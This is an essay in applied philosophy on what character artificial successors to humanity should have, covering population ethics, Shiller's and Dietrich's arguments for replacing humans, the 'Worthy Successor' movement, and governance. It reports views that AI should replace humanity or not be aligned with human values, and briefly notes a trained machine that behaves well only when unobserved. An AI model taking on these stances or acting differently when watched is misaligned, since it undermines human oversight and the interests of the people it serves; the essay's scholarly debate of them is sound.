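# Choosing the Character Traits of Humanity's Artificial Successors

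## What does it mean to choose the character of a successor population?

A successor is an artificial or digital mind that takes over humanity's place, or most of it. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence often ask whether such minds are possible and whether humans should welcome them. A narrower question is what successors should be like, if they do come and somebody controls how they come. Character traits are stable dispositions to feel, judge and act in certain ways. Parents, schools and religions have always tried to shape these traits, but they work with the temperaments people are born with, while the makers of digital minds could choose the temperaments too.

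Suppose a planner, perhaps a government, a company or an international committee, has enough computing hardware to run a billion digital minds and must decide on their character before starting them. It could run copies of outstandingly good people, copies of ordinary people, or a blend of different characters in calculated proportions.

### Copied minds and designed minds

The planner could obtain its minds in two ways. One is emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a functional digital copy of it. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, breaks the job into four parts. Neuroscientists would have to observe and describe the key details of what a brain does, programmers would have to write software that simulates those details, a computer would have to run the software, and somebody would have to supply a virtual body and surroundings good enough for talking,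 reading and typing. Karnofsky expects the first part to be the hard one and guesses that existing hardware could handle the third. Anyone who holds an emulation's file can duplicate it. Each copy begins by thinking as the original person thought, then diverges as it has its own experiences.

A designed mind, by contrast, has traits that its makers set and did not copy from any one person. The line between the two is not always clear. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes "avatars" that carry on the personality and values of someone who has died, and notes that developers might build them either by uploading the person or by training a system on records of the person's life. A trained avatar imitates one person but is not built from a scan, so it is an open question how much of the person's character it has, as opposed to their turns of phrase.

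Succession also comes in two forms. In one, the new minds replace humans entirely, an outcome that the philosopher Derek Shiller has defended in other work. In the other, humans survive as a minority. Karnofsky sketches a version in which a few tens of thousands of people have themselves scanned. Their digital counterparts take jobs, marry, have children whose minds are hybrids of their parents', and copy themselves, until they far outnumber biological humans. The two groups still work together and keep up friendships by email and video. But Karnofsky expects the digital side, because of its numbers and speed, to dominate politics and war and probably to determine what life is like for everyone else. Whether humans survive makes a considerable difference to a planner, because the successors' character would then matter to the remaining humans as well as to the successors, and those humans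 may have no way of revising the choice.

### The three options

The first option is to copy moral exemplars, people whom others consider unusually good and propose as role models. The planner could run a billion copies of one exemplar, or a million copies of each of a thousand exemplars. These populations would be very different even if all the exemplars were equally admirable.

The second option, average human psychology, is ambiguous. It could mean a billion copies of one statistically average person. More plausibly, it means a representative sample of copied minds, in which generous, cruel, placid and anxious people are about as common as they are among living humans. The two populations would have the same average traits, but they are not equivalent because the first has no such variation.

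The third option is a designed mix, a population in which the planner chooses the proportions of different traits. The planner might do this with emulations, by deciding whom to scan and how many copies of each person to run, or with designed minds. One motive for a mix is an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, reported in Eric Schwitzgebel's post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), that society gains when people care intensely about different things.

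Copying exemplars and taking a representative sample are special cases of designing a mix. A population of exemplars is a mix with only one kind of mind, and a representative sample is a mix whose proportions match present-day humanity. The three options differ in how the planner justifies the proportions. A planner who copies exemplars relies on a judgement about individuals, which a planner who takes a sample avoids making. A planner who designs a mix has to predict how a whole society of such minds would behave, which is much harder than judging individuals.

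### Whether such minds will come, and how many

The evidence on whether and when digital minds will be created is largely informed guesswork. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that anyone will ever create one. For creation by a given date, they were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

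Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly a digital population would grow. They asked respondents to assume, whatever they believed, that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and exists by 2040. The median estimate was that digital minds would take five years to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans and ten years to match that of a trillion. The mean estimate for a billion was about 89 years, even excluding respondents who answered "never", because some of the others expected much slower growth. A small number of minds with very large welfare capacities would also reach these thresholds, so the estimates are not predictions of how many digital minds there will be.

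These figures should be discounted somewhat because, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, their sample probably overrepresents people who already find digital minds plausible or important. This could make a large difference. For creation by 2040, the median was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds and 15% among professional forecasters, although the sample included only seven forecasters, too few to settle anything.

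The answers about the type of mind matter more directly to the planner. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they thought machine-learning systems were more likely to come first, with a median of 50%, compared with 15% for brain simulations. If they are right about the order, the first planners will be dealing with designed minds. Planners who wanted to copy an exemplar, or a sample of ordinary people, would have to wait for scanning technology or train systems to imitate them.

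Shiller's estimate instead counts AI systems, conscious or not, that show enough, though not necessarily all, of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable and distinctive personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Shiller adds up projections for separate kinds of product and gets a median of about 4.8 million such systems in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The upper figure for 2050 is 91 billion. The sum does not account for how demand for one product might affect demand for another, and Shiller describes the whole exercise as speculative.

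On these medians, there would be roughly a billion digital minds, as many as the planner creates, in the late 2040s. Most would be virtual friends, assistants and characters for games of pretence, and Shiller expects few systems to pursue their own ends, so this would not be a population of successors. Posthumous avatars, the nearest thing on the list to a copied person, would probably remain a niche. How much personality these systems have would depend largely on what consumers find comfortable, and Shiller suggests that a hostile public would get blander ones. Companies may well set the character of a very large number of digital minds, one product at a time, without anybody planning a population.

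### Why this is a question of population ethics

The planner's options contain different minds, and possibly different numbers of them, whereas most moral comparisons concern the same people under different conditions. Population ethics, and in particular population axiology, deals with such options. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines a population axiology as an ordering of states of affairs from better to worse, where the number and identity of those who ever live may vary.

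The first difficulty is the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to the fact that if your parents had conceived a child a little later, a different sperm and egg would have met and someone else would exist instead of you. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that depletes its natural resources. People do slightly better for two centuries, after which the quality of life falls sharply. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living after the decline would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Anyone who holds that what is bad must be bad for someone (the person-affecting intuition) then seems committed to saying that depletion was not wrong. Parfit thought there was obviously some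 moral reason against depletion.

The planner is in the same position, and more directly. Suppose it carelessly copies an anxious, resentful person a billion times, and the copies' lives are still worth living. None of the copies can complain that a better choice would have left them better off, because they would then not have existed.

The argument does not cover lives that are worse than no life at all, and it does not excuse harm to existing humans who have to live alongside the new minds. It is also less clear what counts as the same mind in software. If an engineer lowers the anxiety trait just before starting a designed mind, the result could be a different mind or the same mind in a happier condition. If it is the same mind, the original setting would have harmed somebody after all. Some philosophers try to dissolve the whole problem by questioning assumptions about identity of this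 kind. That does not help with choosing which person to scan, however, and the first two options consist entirely of such choices.

Philosophers have tried several other replies. Some accept that the choice wrongs no one and is not wrong. Others argue that an act can harm a person without making that person worse off, or that the fault lies in the chooser's motives. Many consequentialists give up the person-affecting intuition and compare populations by how much wellbeing each contains, regardless of whose it is. A planner could then calculate which population is better, but there is more than one way to do the calculation.

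### Three ways of ranking populations

Let *n* be the number of minds and *w* their average wellbeing, with zero marking the point above which a life is worth living. Greaves sets out the following views, among others:

- The total view values a population at *n* × *w*.
- The average view values it at *w*.
- Critical-level views value it at *n* × (*w* − *c*), where *c* is a positive constant. An extra life improves the world only if it goes better than *c*.

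If the planner must create exactly a billion minds, the three views agree, because with *n* fixed each of them favours the higher average. They can disagree once character affects how many minds the planner can create. It probably would, because hardware limits the planner and some kinds of mind may need less of it than others. The views would disagree, for example, if the same machines could run either one billion curious, reflective minds with a wellbeing of 80 each or four billion placid ones with a wellbeing of 30 each (these figures are invented).

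| View | 1 billion minds at 80 | 4 billion minds at 30 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | 120 billion | The placid four billion |
| Average | 80 | 30 | The reflective billion |
| Critical level, *c* = 10 | 70 billion | 80 billion | The placid four billion |
| Critical level, *c* = 20 | 60 billion | 40 billion | The reflective billion |

The critical-level verdict flips at a *c* of about 13, and nothing in the theory itself dictates that number.

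Each view has unwelcome implications. The total view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Dropping the total view does not easily avoid this conclusion. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy* presents a simple argument for it that begins with the excellent population and moves to one a hundred times larger in which life is 99.9% as good. Many people would call that an improvement. After about 4,600 such steps, the quality of life has fallen to one hundredth of its original level, and if "better than" carries over from step to step, the final population is better than the first. Anyone who rejects this result must reject some step or deny that "better than" carries over. Some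 philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others argue that nearly every credible theory implies some version of it, so it gives no special reason to reject the total view.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has other problems. *Population Ethics*, a chapter on the teaching site utilitarianism.net, points out that almost everyone prefers the present world of eight billion people to a world with a single, slightly happier inhabitant, which has the higher average. Worse, the average view can favour adding misery. Suppose we start with the billion minds at 80. Adding a million tormented minds at −20 lowers the average only to about 79.9, whereas adding a billion contented minds at 60 lowers it to 70. On the average view, adding the tormented million is therefore better, a result Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level views imply it too, because they count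 a large number of lives between zero and *c* as a large loss. They also imply a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the vast population has lives just above *c* rather than just above zero. Raising *c* makes this weaker version easier to accept but the Sadistic Conclusion harder to accept.

Greaves reports impossibility theorems proving that no axiology can satisfy all of the requirements that most people find compelling, so the planner will have to give up at least one. With human populations, one can perhaps treat the extreme cases as purely theoretical. That is harder when copying a mind is as easy as copying a file, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population size is only one of several ways in which digital minds might far exceed humans. The standard views also place no value on variety in itself, and William MacAskill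 objects in Forethought's *The Saturation View* that nearly all of them imply a preference for endless copies of the single best-off mind.

### Good people, good lives and good societies

In almost all of this literature, as Greaves notes, a population is just a list of lives with a wellbeing level for each. Character is not on the list, so it counts only through its effect on how well lives go, and how much it counts depends heavily on what wellbeing is.

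Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, with friendship and knowledge as typical candidates for the good things. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes this scheme and then criticises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being*, most philosophers assume that the same account of well-being applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI.

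The three accounts often agree about human beings, because people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. A planner who sets the traits could create minds about which the accounts disagree. Raising every mind's baseline mood would satisfy a hedonist, and building minds that want only what they are certain to get would satisfy a desire theorist. An objective list theorist would say that a billion cheerful, easily pleased minds have very little wellbeing if they have no friendships and understand nothing. The same encyclopedia entry describes a thought experiment that tests this reaction. A soul awaiting birth may choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which is faintly pleasant and can last as long as the soul likes. Simple hedonism implies that the oyster's life is better if it is long enough, but many people say they would never choose it.

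Wellbeing on any of these accounts is also distinct from moral goodness. Giving money to charity may be good of me, but whether it is good for me is an open question. A flourishing population also needs more than many flourishing individuals, since its common life has to keep working. The planner's options can score quite differently on moral goodness, individual wellbeing and how well the population functions. An exemplar who gives away nearly everything, and lies awake over what she could not give, is a very good person whose own life may be hard. A cheerful, mildly selfish neighbour is less admirable and possibly better off, and human institutions have long worked with people like him in them. A designed mix might even include some suspicious, quarrelsome auditors to keep everybody else safer, though few would admire them and they would not enjoy themselves much.

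## Should humanity choose its successors' traits at all, and who would decide?

Anyone choosing between kinds of successor has already assumed that there should be successors. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) defends that assumption, arguing that humanity should give way because its replacements could have better characters and better lives than evolution has given us. Most of this reason for giving way would disappear if their makers could not control what they were like.

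### The case for giving way

Shiller begins by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way their makers wish. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and have as much free will as humans do. Shiller also assumes that their makers could leave out human vices fairly easily. Evolution selected for survival rather than wellbeing, and it left people with bodies that decay, desires they cannot satisfy and a readiness to be cruel to one another, especially to outsiders. Shiller regards these traits as peculiarities of one species that other intelligent beings need not share.

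Shiller then adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle. It holds that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. He argues for it from a principle that most people already accept, that we should not benefit ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more. It seems wrong to go on heating the climate for profit, even though many of the people who suffer would owe their existence to the pollution (the non-identity problem). He offers two arguments that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm must also accept a duty to benefit.

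The first argument is that the two duties are hard to tell apart when our choices determine who exists. A ban on lowering wellbeing must then mean a ban on choosing the population with less of it, which amounts to a duty to choose the one with more. The second argument is that almost any large policy will have mixed effects, including some harm in the far future, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

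This second argument shows that future benefits must have some weight, but Shiller needs more than that. A person who gives a benefit a tenth of the weight of an equal harm can still approve policies that do far more good than harm. Such a person might even approve of replacement, because Shiller thinks a lasting utopia would benefit every later generation. But then the argument depends heavily on that utopia coming about.

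Land, energy and labour are finite, and artificial creatures might use them to live much better lives than humans do. Once that is possible, Shiller says, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave these resources to the artificial creatures.

Shiller says the argument for replacing humanity does not justify forcing replacement on unwilling people and does not call for suicide. Each generation could have fewer human children, or have artificial ones instead, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether any of this is a duty and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have human children anyway. In a footnote, he goes further and says it is about equally plausible that we should replace all other animals too, because there is so much suffering in nature.

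### From one child to a population

Shiller compares his principle to Procreative Beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Under this principle, prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life they can expect to go best. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in ordinary reproduction, but Shiller points out that the principle does not require the child to be human, so parents should choose an artificial child if it would have a better life. Shiller still prefers his own principle because it also counts the benefits to all later generations.

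Choosing traits for a whole population raises some problems that the parents in Savulescu's argument do not face when choosing for one child. A trait can be good for one child because few others have it. Exceptional competitiveness may help one child get ahead, but if every child has it, nobody gets ahead and everybody has to live among highly competitive people. Parents who each choose the best child may therefore produce a worse generation than if they had coordinated. If parents each choose an artificial child, humanity may also end without anyone having decided that it should.

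Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, accepts that Procreative Beneficence leads to replacement and takes this as a reason to reconsider the principle. He thinks it asks too much of parents, whose own happiness matters morally and affects how well they bring up their children. He also argues that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion because it tells parents to maximise. This second objection is doubtful, because Savulescu's formula compares the possible children of one set of parents and does not tell them how many to have. Shiller's thesis does involve population size, through resources, but it does not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion either, because it requires successors to have significantly better lives than humans.

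Balistreri prefers a principle of parental responsibility, which asks parents to ensure that their child has a good life, though not the best possible one. Parents could then choose a human child even if an artificial one would be happier. But he adds that artificial persons might take over most of the important jobs and public offices, until a human child could no longer expect a satisfying life. Responsible parents would then have a reason to choose an artificial child. A planner should be wary of this reason, because the planner would have created it by filling the world with artificial persons.

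### Three objections and Shiller's replies

Imperfection may make our lives better. Difficult achievements seem more valuable than easy ones, and someone who instantly got whatever they wanted might be happy without having a meaningful life. Shiller largely grants this, but replies that if it is good for a creature to die or to fail repeatedly at romance, its makers could build that in. He also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery. And we don't deliberately teach children bad habits, such as mismanaging money, to make their later successes more meaningful.

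The point about coincidence is convincing, because hardly anyone believes that a good life needs cancer and cruelty. But designers would have to know which hardships help. Humans have thousands of years of experience with their own hardships and none with those of an invented mind. A woman who learned that somebody had installed her insecurities for her own good might also find less meaning in overcoming them. Shiller's reply shows that a better set of imperfections is possible, but finding it is a large part of the planner's job.

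The next objection is that humans could improve themselves. Medicine might cure ageing, and genetic changes might cure cruelty. Shiller answers that it will probably be easier to design new creatures than to repair bodies and brains that nobody designed for repair. Genes and environments interact in complicated ways, so removing one flaw could create others. Even perfected humans would need food, space and property, while artificial creatures might need much less.

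Shiller's 2017 prediction that artificial intelligence would advance faster than psychology has held up well. But making systems more capable does not by itself give them happy lives or good characters. His argument about resources also applies only to biological humans, since an emulation of a human mind needs no farmland. Its operators could perhaps edit its traits too, so someone who wants to improve humanity rather than replace it could scan people and work on the copies. Shiller's reply is therefore a good argument against insisting on human bodies, but a much weaker one against keeping human minds.

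Finally, humans might be worth keeping because they add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and pandas do. Shiller agrees that something of value would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over the whole Earth. But he replies that artificial minds could differ from one another more than humans do, and that they might leave room for wild nature, which humans have damaged badly. He adds that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety, and that if the human species has value in itself, a few small human communities would be enough to preserve it.

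The first of these answers describes something makers could do but might not. The appeal to fairness also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. The non-identity problem applies here too, and Shiller's main principle avoids it by comparing populations rather than relying on individuals' complaints. The small human communities are the most interesting answer, because they would let humanity survive as a minority instead of going extinct. But their members would depend almost entirely on the successors' goodwill. Balistreri objects that it would be wrong to create humans merely because they were useful to artificial persons, particularly if those humans could not hope for satisfying lives. The same objection applies to keeping humans as specimens of their species.

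Shiller allows that readers may treat his argument as a reductio and reject one of its assumptions rather than accept its conclusion. He suggests three ways to do this. They could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or know that they have done so. They could maintain that humans have some irreplaceable value. Or they could say that we owe little to future generations, which he considers an extreme view. He calls the doubt about knowing whether such minds exist very reasonable, but warns that it does not settle the moral question. Someone who relies on it would have to accept replacement if science removed the doubt.

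### Replacing humans because they are bad

Shiller's successors are better mainly because their lives go better. Dietrich's *Homo sapiens 2.0* argues for replacing humanity because its successors could be morally better. On his account, moral growth is realising that other beings have fears and hopes as you do and that, since you matter, they matter too. He calls this the Copernican turn, because it means giving up the belief that you are at the centre of the universe. It requires sympathy as well as reasoning. Dietrich thinks we have a duty to keep improving in this way, because falling short means continuing to do horrible things to people and animals.

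He doubts that humans can improve much further. He argues that evolution gave us strong preferences for our kin, for our own group and for mating, and that these preferences lead to the abuse of stepchildren, racism and rape. He thinks machines without this history could have human intelligence and sympathy without these vices, and would see at once that slavery is wrong, which took humans thousands of years. He concludes that we should build these machines and then leave.

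Some of this evolutionary psychology is heavily disputed, especially the account of rape. Even if it were all correct, the argument would still have trouble, because Dietrich's own examples include whole societies that turned against slavery and discrimination without any change in their genes. An inherited tendency to be cruel therefore does not fix how much cruelty there will be. He also makes sympathy sound too easy to build. He correctly observes that there are many intelligent and evil people, so intelligence alone does not produce concern for others. But he first says that sympathy is part of making the Copernican turn, and later that the turn gives rise to sympathy. An engineer would still need to know how to build a machine that makes the turn.

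Some artificial minds would inherit traits from human evolution. Companies train current systems on human writing, which contains a great deal of spite and prejudice as well as kindness. An emulation would inherit even more, since it would copy an evolved brain. Dietrich's argument therefore favours designed minds over both exemplars and ordinary people, provided their makers can keep human vices out of the material those minds learn from. Shiller assumes that this will be comparatively easy, but he gives too little support for that assumption.

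### Worthy successors

These ideas have spread beyond philosophy journals. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. The organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks we should be willing to let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have kinds of experience that we cannot imagine. Samuel met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium.

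*Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, features the British cosmologist under the heading "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In Faggella's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be to miss the chance of a far more diverse and potent future. The computer scientist Richard Sutton is similarly relaxed about biological extinction. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accuses those who think this way of playing dice with humanity's future, and says doing so should be a crime.

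Some people in this movement would not want a planner to choose the traits. According to Vox, they argue that AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to align them with human values. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

Humanity can hardly avoid shaping its successors' traits. Whoever picks the training data and decides which behaviour to reward will influence a designed mind's character, whether or not they mean to. A successor can also only be worthy by some standard. If the standard is bliss, a cruel but blissful population would meet it. Faggella and Rees stress consciousness and potential, but a planner who agreed with them would still need to decide how successors should treat one another.

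### If nobody is there to experience it

Rees's condition that the successors be conscious is very important. Dietrich thinks they will meet it automatically, because humans are intelligent machines and are conscious. But that shows only that intelligence and consciousness can occur together in brains, not that every intelligent machine would be conscious.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler considers what unconscious successors would be worth. If hedonism is false, an unconscious system might still have some of the things that make a life go well, such as knowledge and satisfied desires. Erler doubts that these would be worth much without any conscious experience. He thinks few people would want many extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, never aware of anything, even if they acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or became superb pianists in that time.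 He also imagines a world where systems like DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero keep advancing chess, science and culture while no conscious being notices.

These are appeals to intuition, and a committed objective list theorist could resist them by holding, for example, that a proof has value even if no one ever understands it. But Erler needs only the more modest claim that this value is doubtful, since a doubtful value would hardly make up for the loss of every conscious human.

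Without a reliable test for consciousness, the planner faces a gamble. Let *p* be the probability that the successors are conscious, and suppose their lives have no value if they are not. Let *k* be the wellbeing that conscious successors would get from a given stock of resources, divided by the wellbeing humans would get from it. Replacement has the higher expected value whenever *p* × *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 20, a probability of 6% is enough, so a planner who maximized expected value would accept a 94% chance of a world in which nobody experiences anything. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, which would let humans replace themselves later if better tests were developed and avoid an extinction they could not reverse in the meantime.

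### Staying with humanity

Someone could accept that the successors would be conscious, happier and kinder and still refuse to let them replace us. Most parents would not exchange their children for better-behaved ones, even if they don't believe their own are the best. Attachment to humanity might work the same way, and we may want our own descendants to exist because they are ours.

Shiller replies that attachments of this kind also lead people to favour their own sex or race. The comparison is partly fair. Racial favouritism is wrong largely because it denies existing people what we owe them, whereas refusing to create successors denies nothing to anyone who exists. But once artificial persons did exist, a human who dismissed their interests because of what they were made of would be much closer to a racist. Partiality is therefore a better reason not to start a replacement than to mistreat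 successors who already exist.

It also raises a problem under Shiller's own principle, which applies only when the harm to existing people is comparatively small. He considers whether the last generation would be lonely or distressed. But if people's lives go worse when their deepest desires are unfulfilled, and most people want humanity to continue, replacement could harm them greatly even if everyone died comfortably. That harm would still have to outweigh the benefits to a very large number of successors, and someone who counts all wellbeing equally may doubt that it would. Someone who gives special weight to their own community need not accept that comparison.

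A person who is partial to humanity could still accept very strange descendants if every generation understood the next one and wanted it to exist. This condition favours gradual change over handing the world to newly designed strangers. It may also favour emulations, which at least begin with human memories and loyalties. People who share this partiality could reasonably disagree about whether a copy of a neighbour counts as one of us.

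In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a different successor, a civilisation made wiser with AI's help. Nobody would then have to pick one kind of mind to inherit everything. People today could also leave much of the decision to a society that understands minds better than ours does. But they would need to recognise greater wisdom and stop anyone in a hurry from deciding first.

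### Who could rightly choose?

AI developers currently do most of the choosing. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, which is a good reason to consult them. But technical knowledge does not entitle a company to decide whether humanity should continue, and companies stand to profit from a generous view of their own products.

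Reproductive freedom, which Shiller appeals to, might give individual families a better claim to decide, but it can hardly cover an enthusiast with enough hardware to run a million copies of one mind. We let parents make very large decisions about their children without a vote partly because nobody can have a million children.

Governments could decide on everyone's behalf. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* collects remarks on this by the head of Anthropic. Amodei told CBS he was concerned that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could, and that he would favour oversight, or "some kind of joint governance", by a combination of elected governments. He expected this to take years. He has also suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic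 wants its model to have, though he would not do it now because legislation is so slow. Governments also have their own interests. Balistreri notes that a state might encourage the creation of artificial persons, with tax breaks for example, because of their greater intellectual capacity. A state might also prefer them to be obedient.

Obsolete objects that the public has had no say in whether to build such systems at all. Anthropic once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but the post describes such exercises as little more than market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers. It expects that any public would reject developing self-improving AI in a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Samuel similarly thinks that the average person would find the symposium's ideas repugnant. Both are probably right, but they are guessing about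 public opinion, and people could answer "Should AI replace humanity?" quite differently from "May your grandchildren upload themselves?"

A public vote would have real authority over whether to begin, because it would at least give the people who stand to be replaced a say. Shiller's condition, that nobody should force replacement on people who do not want it, seems to require something like such a vote. The condition may require more than a majority, since the outvoted minority would lose their future too. A vote in one country also could not represent the rest of the world.

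Voting is less suitable for choosing characters. Suppose three equal groups of voters each want successors to have exactly two of three traits. One group wants ambition and fearlessness, another wants ambition and stubbornness, and the last wants fearlessness and stubbornness. All of them think the three traits together would be dangerous. If they vote on one trait at a time, each trait wins by two to one, and the successors get all three. Voting on complete characters avoids this mistake, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever draws up the list of candidates.

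The successors have the most at stake, but nobody can consult them before they exist, and their approval afterwards may not mean much. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be acceptable to create artificial persons who enjoy serving us. Balistreri objects that happy servants would still be slaves, because their makers would have taken away their chance to choose another life. The same problem arises with any trait, because if engineers design successors to be satisfied with their own character, the successors' approval, however many of them give it, shows only that the design worked.

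Balistreri's solution is to educate artificial persons rather than program them. A child can later reject what her parents taught her, and he suggests letting artificial minds grow up gradually so that they have time to do the same. Education cannot replace programming entirely, since a mind must already have some traits, such as curiosity or a wish to please, before anyone can teach it. But makers could choose starting traits that leave a mind able to question and revise the rest.

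Balistreri recognises the risk that minds free to reject our values might conclude that the world would be better without humans. He thinks that if education cannot reliably influence them, we should not create artificial persons at all. The risk is at least easier to manage if the makers start on a small scale. If ten trial minds come to hate the characters they were given, the makers can still listen to them before anyone runs a billion copies.

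## What would a population copied from moral exemplars be like?

A planner who copied a moral exemplar would not have to define goodness. The planner would only need to find someone unusually good and run as many copies of that person's mind as the hardware allowed. But every copy would also have that person's many other traits.

### Pointing instead of defining

Exemplarism is a moral theory that starts from good people rather than from a definition of goodness. *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) models it on an account of words like "gold" by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People could talk about gold thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure, because "gold" meant whatever was the same stuff as the samples they pointed at. Similarly, Zagzebski says that good persons are "persons like that", where we point at somebody like Confucius or Francis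 of Assisi. We can pick out good people this way without knowing what makes them good, and even while believing something false about it.

We identify moral exemplars by admiring them. Zagzebski trusts admiration when it survives reflection and other people's criticism, much as we trust our eyesight, though she does not think it is infallible. She defines the rest of morality by reference to the people we admire. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, a duty is something they would feel guilty for not doing, and a good life is the kind of life they desire. She leaves it to biographers and psychologists to discover what makes these people good, as chemists discovered the nature of gold.

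Emulation would let planners who can recognize a moral exemplar reproduce her character without knowing which of her properties make her good. Without that knowledge, however, they would have to copy all of her properties, including, say, her short temper and her fear of dogs.

There is some evidence that people are better at identifying moral exemplars than at describing them. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, asked two samples of about 200 American adults what sort of person performs acts such as giving a kidney to a stranger. The respondents correctly expected these people to give up more for others. But they also expected them to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open-minded than average, and were right about only one of six broad personality traits. A designer who built an altruist from this description would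 have worked hard on traits such as outgoingness and conscientiousness, which have little to do with this kind of altruism. Copying an actual donor would have avoided the mistake without the designer having to know about it.

Another advantage of copying is that it preserves judgement nobody knows how to write down. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, follow Aristotle in thinking that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular situations, so programmers cannot supply it in advance as a set of rules. They give the example of an elderly woman who gets on a full bus. The difficult part is noticing that she needs a seat, because nobody announces that a moral question has come up. Once you have noticed, it is easy to decide what to do.

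Zagzebski acknowledges that the comparison with gold fails in one important way. A community could hardly be wrong about most of what it calls gold, but it could admire the wrong people so consistently that its idea of goodness was mistaken. Her remedy is reflection, but people who reflect on whether they should admire a conqueror presumably use some standard other than their admiration of him. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, prefers Adam Smith's approach, which traces moral concepts to everyday life and judges conduct as an impartial spectator would. If he is right, exemplars are good evidence about morality but not its foundation. That is enough for a planner, who needs to find good people but doesn't need to explain why they are good.

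### Training machines to imitate exemplars

Until engineers can scan brains, a planner could copy exemplars only by training machines to imitate them. Berberich and Diepold propose using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers specify a reward and the machine learns to behave in ways that earn it. In the inverse version, the machine observes an exemplar's behaviour and estimates what reward she is most probably pursuing. It then trains on that estimate until its behaviour resembles hers.

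Different motives can produce the same behaviour. A man who always gives up his seat may want to help, or he may want the other passengers to think well of him. An observer could tell which only by watching him when he thought no one was watching, and a machine that inferred the wrong motive would behave well until it thought it was unobserved.

Finding suitable data is another problem. Berberich and Diepold consider using Plutarch, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, but conclude that such records are probably too few and describe situations too different from ours. They suggest asking many living people to respond to a standard set of moral situations instead. They expect people to behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded. A machine that imitated people only at their best might end up better than any of them, but it would learn very little about how decent people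 behave when they are tired and stressed.

A language model can already adopt a particular person's style. Rusnak and Seals (2025), in *EudAImonia*, think a model could act better by mimicking famous exemplars of prudence, but that this would not give it any inner character. They propose training a model to criticise itself instead. It would compare its answer with a list of virtues, explain the motives behind the answer, ask what motives a virtuous person would have had, and revise. Further training would then reward both virtuous answers and virtuous explanations.

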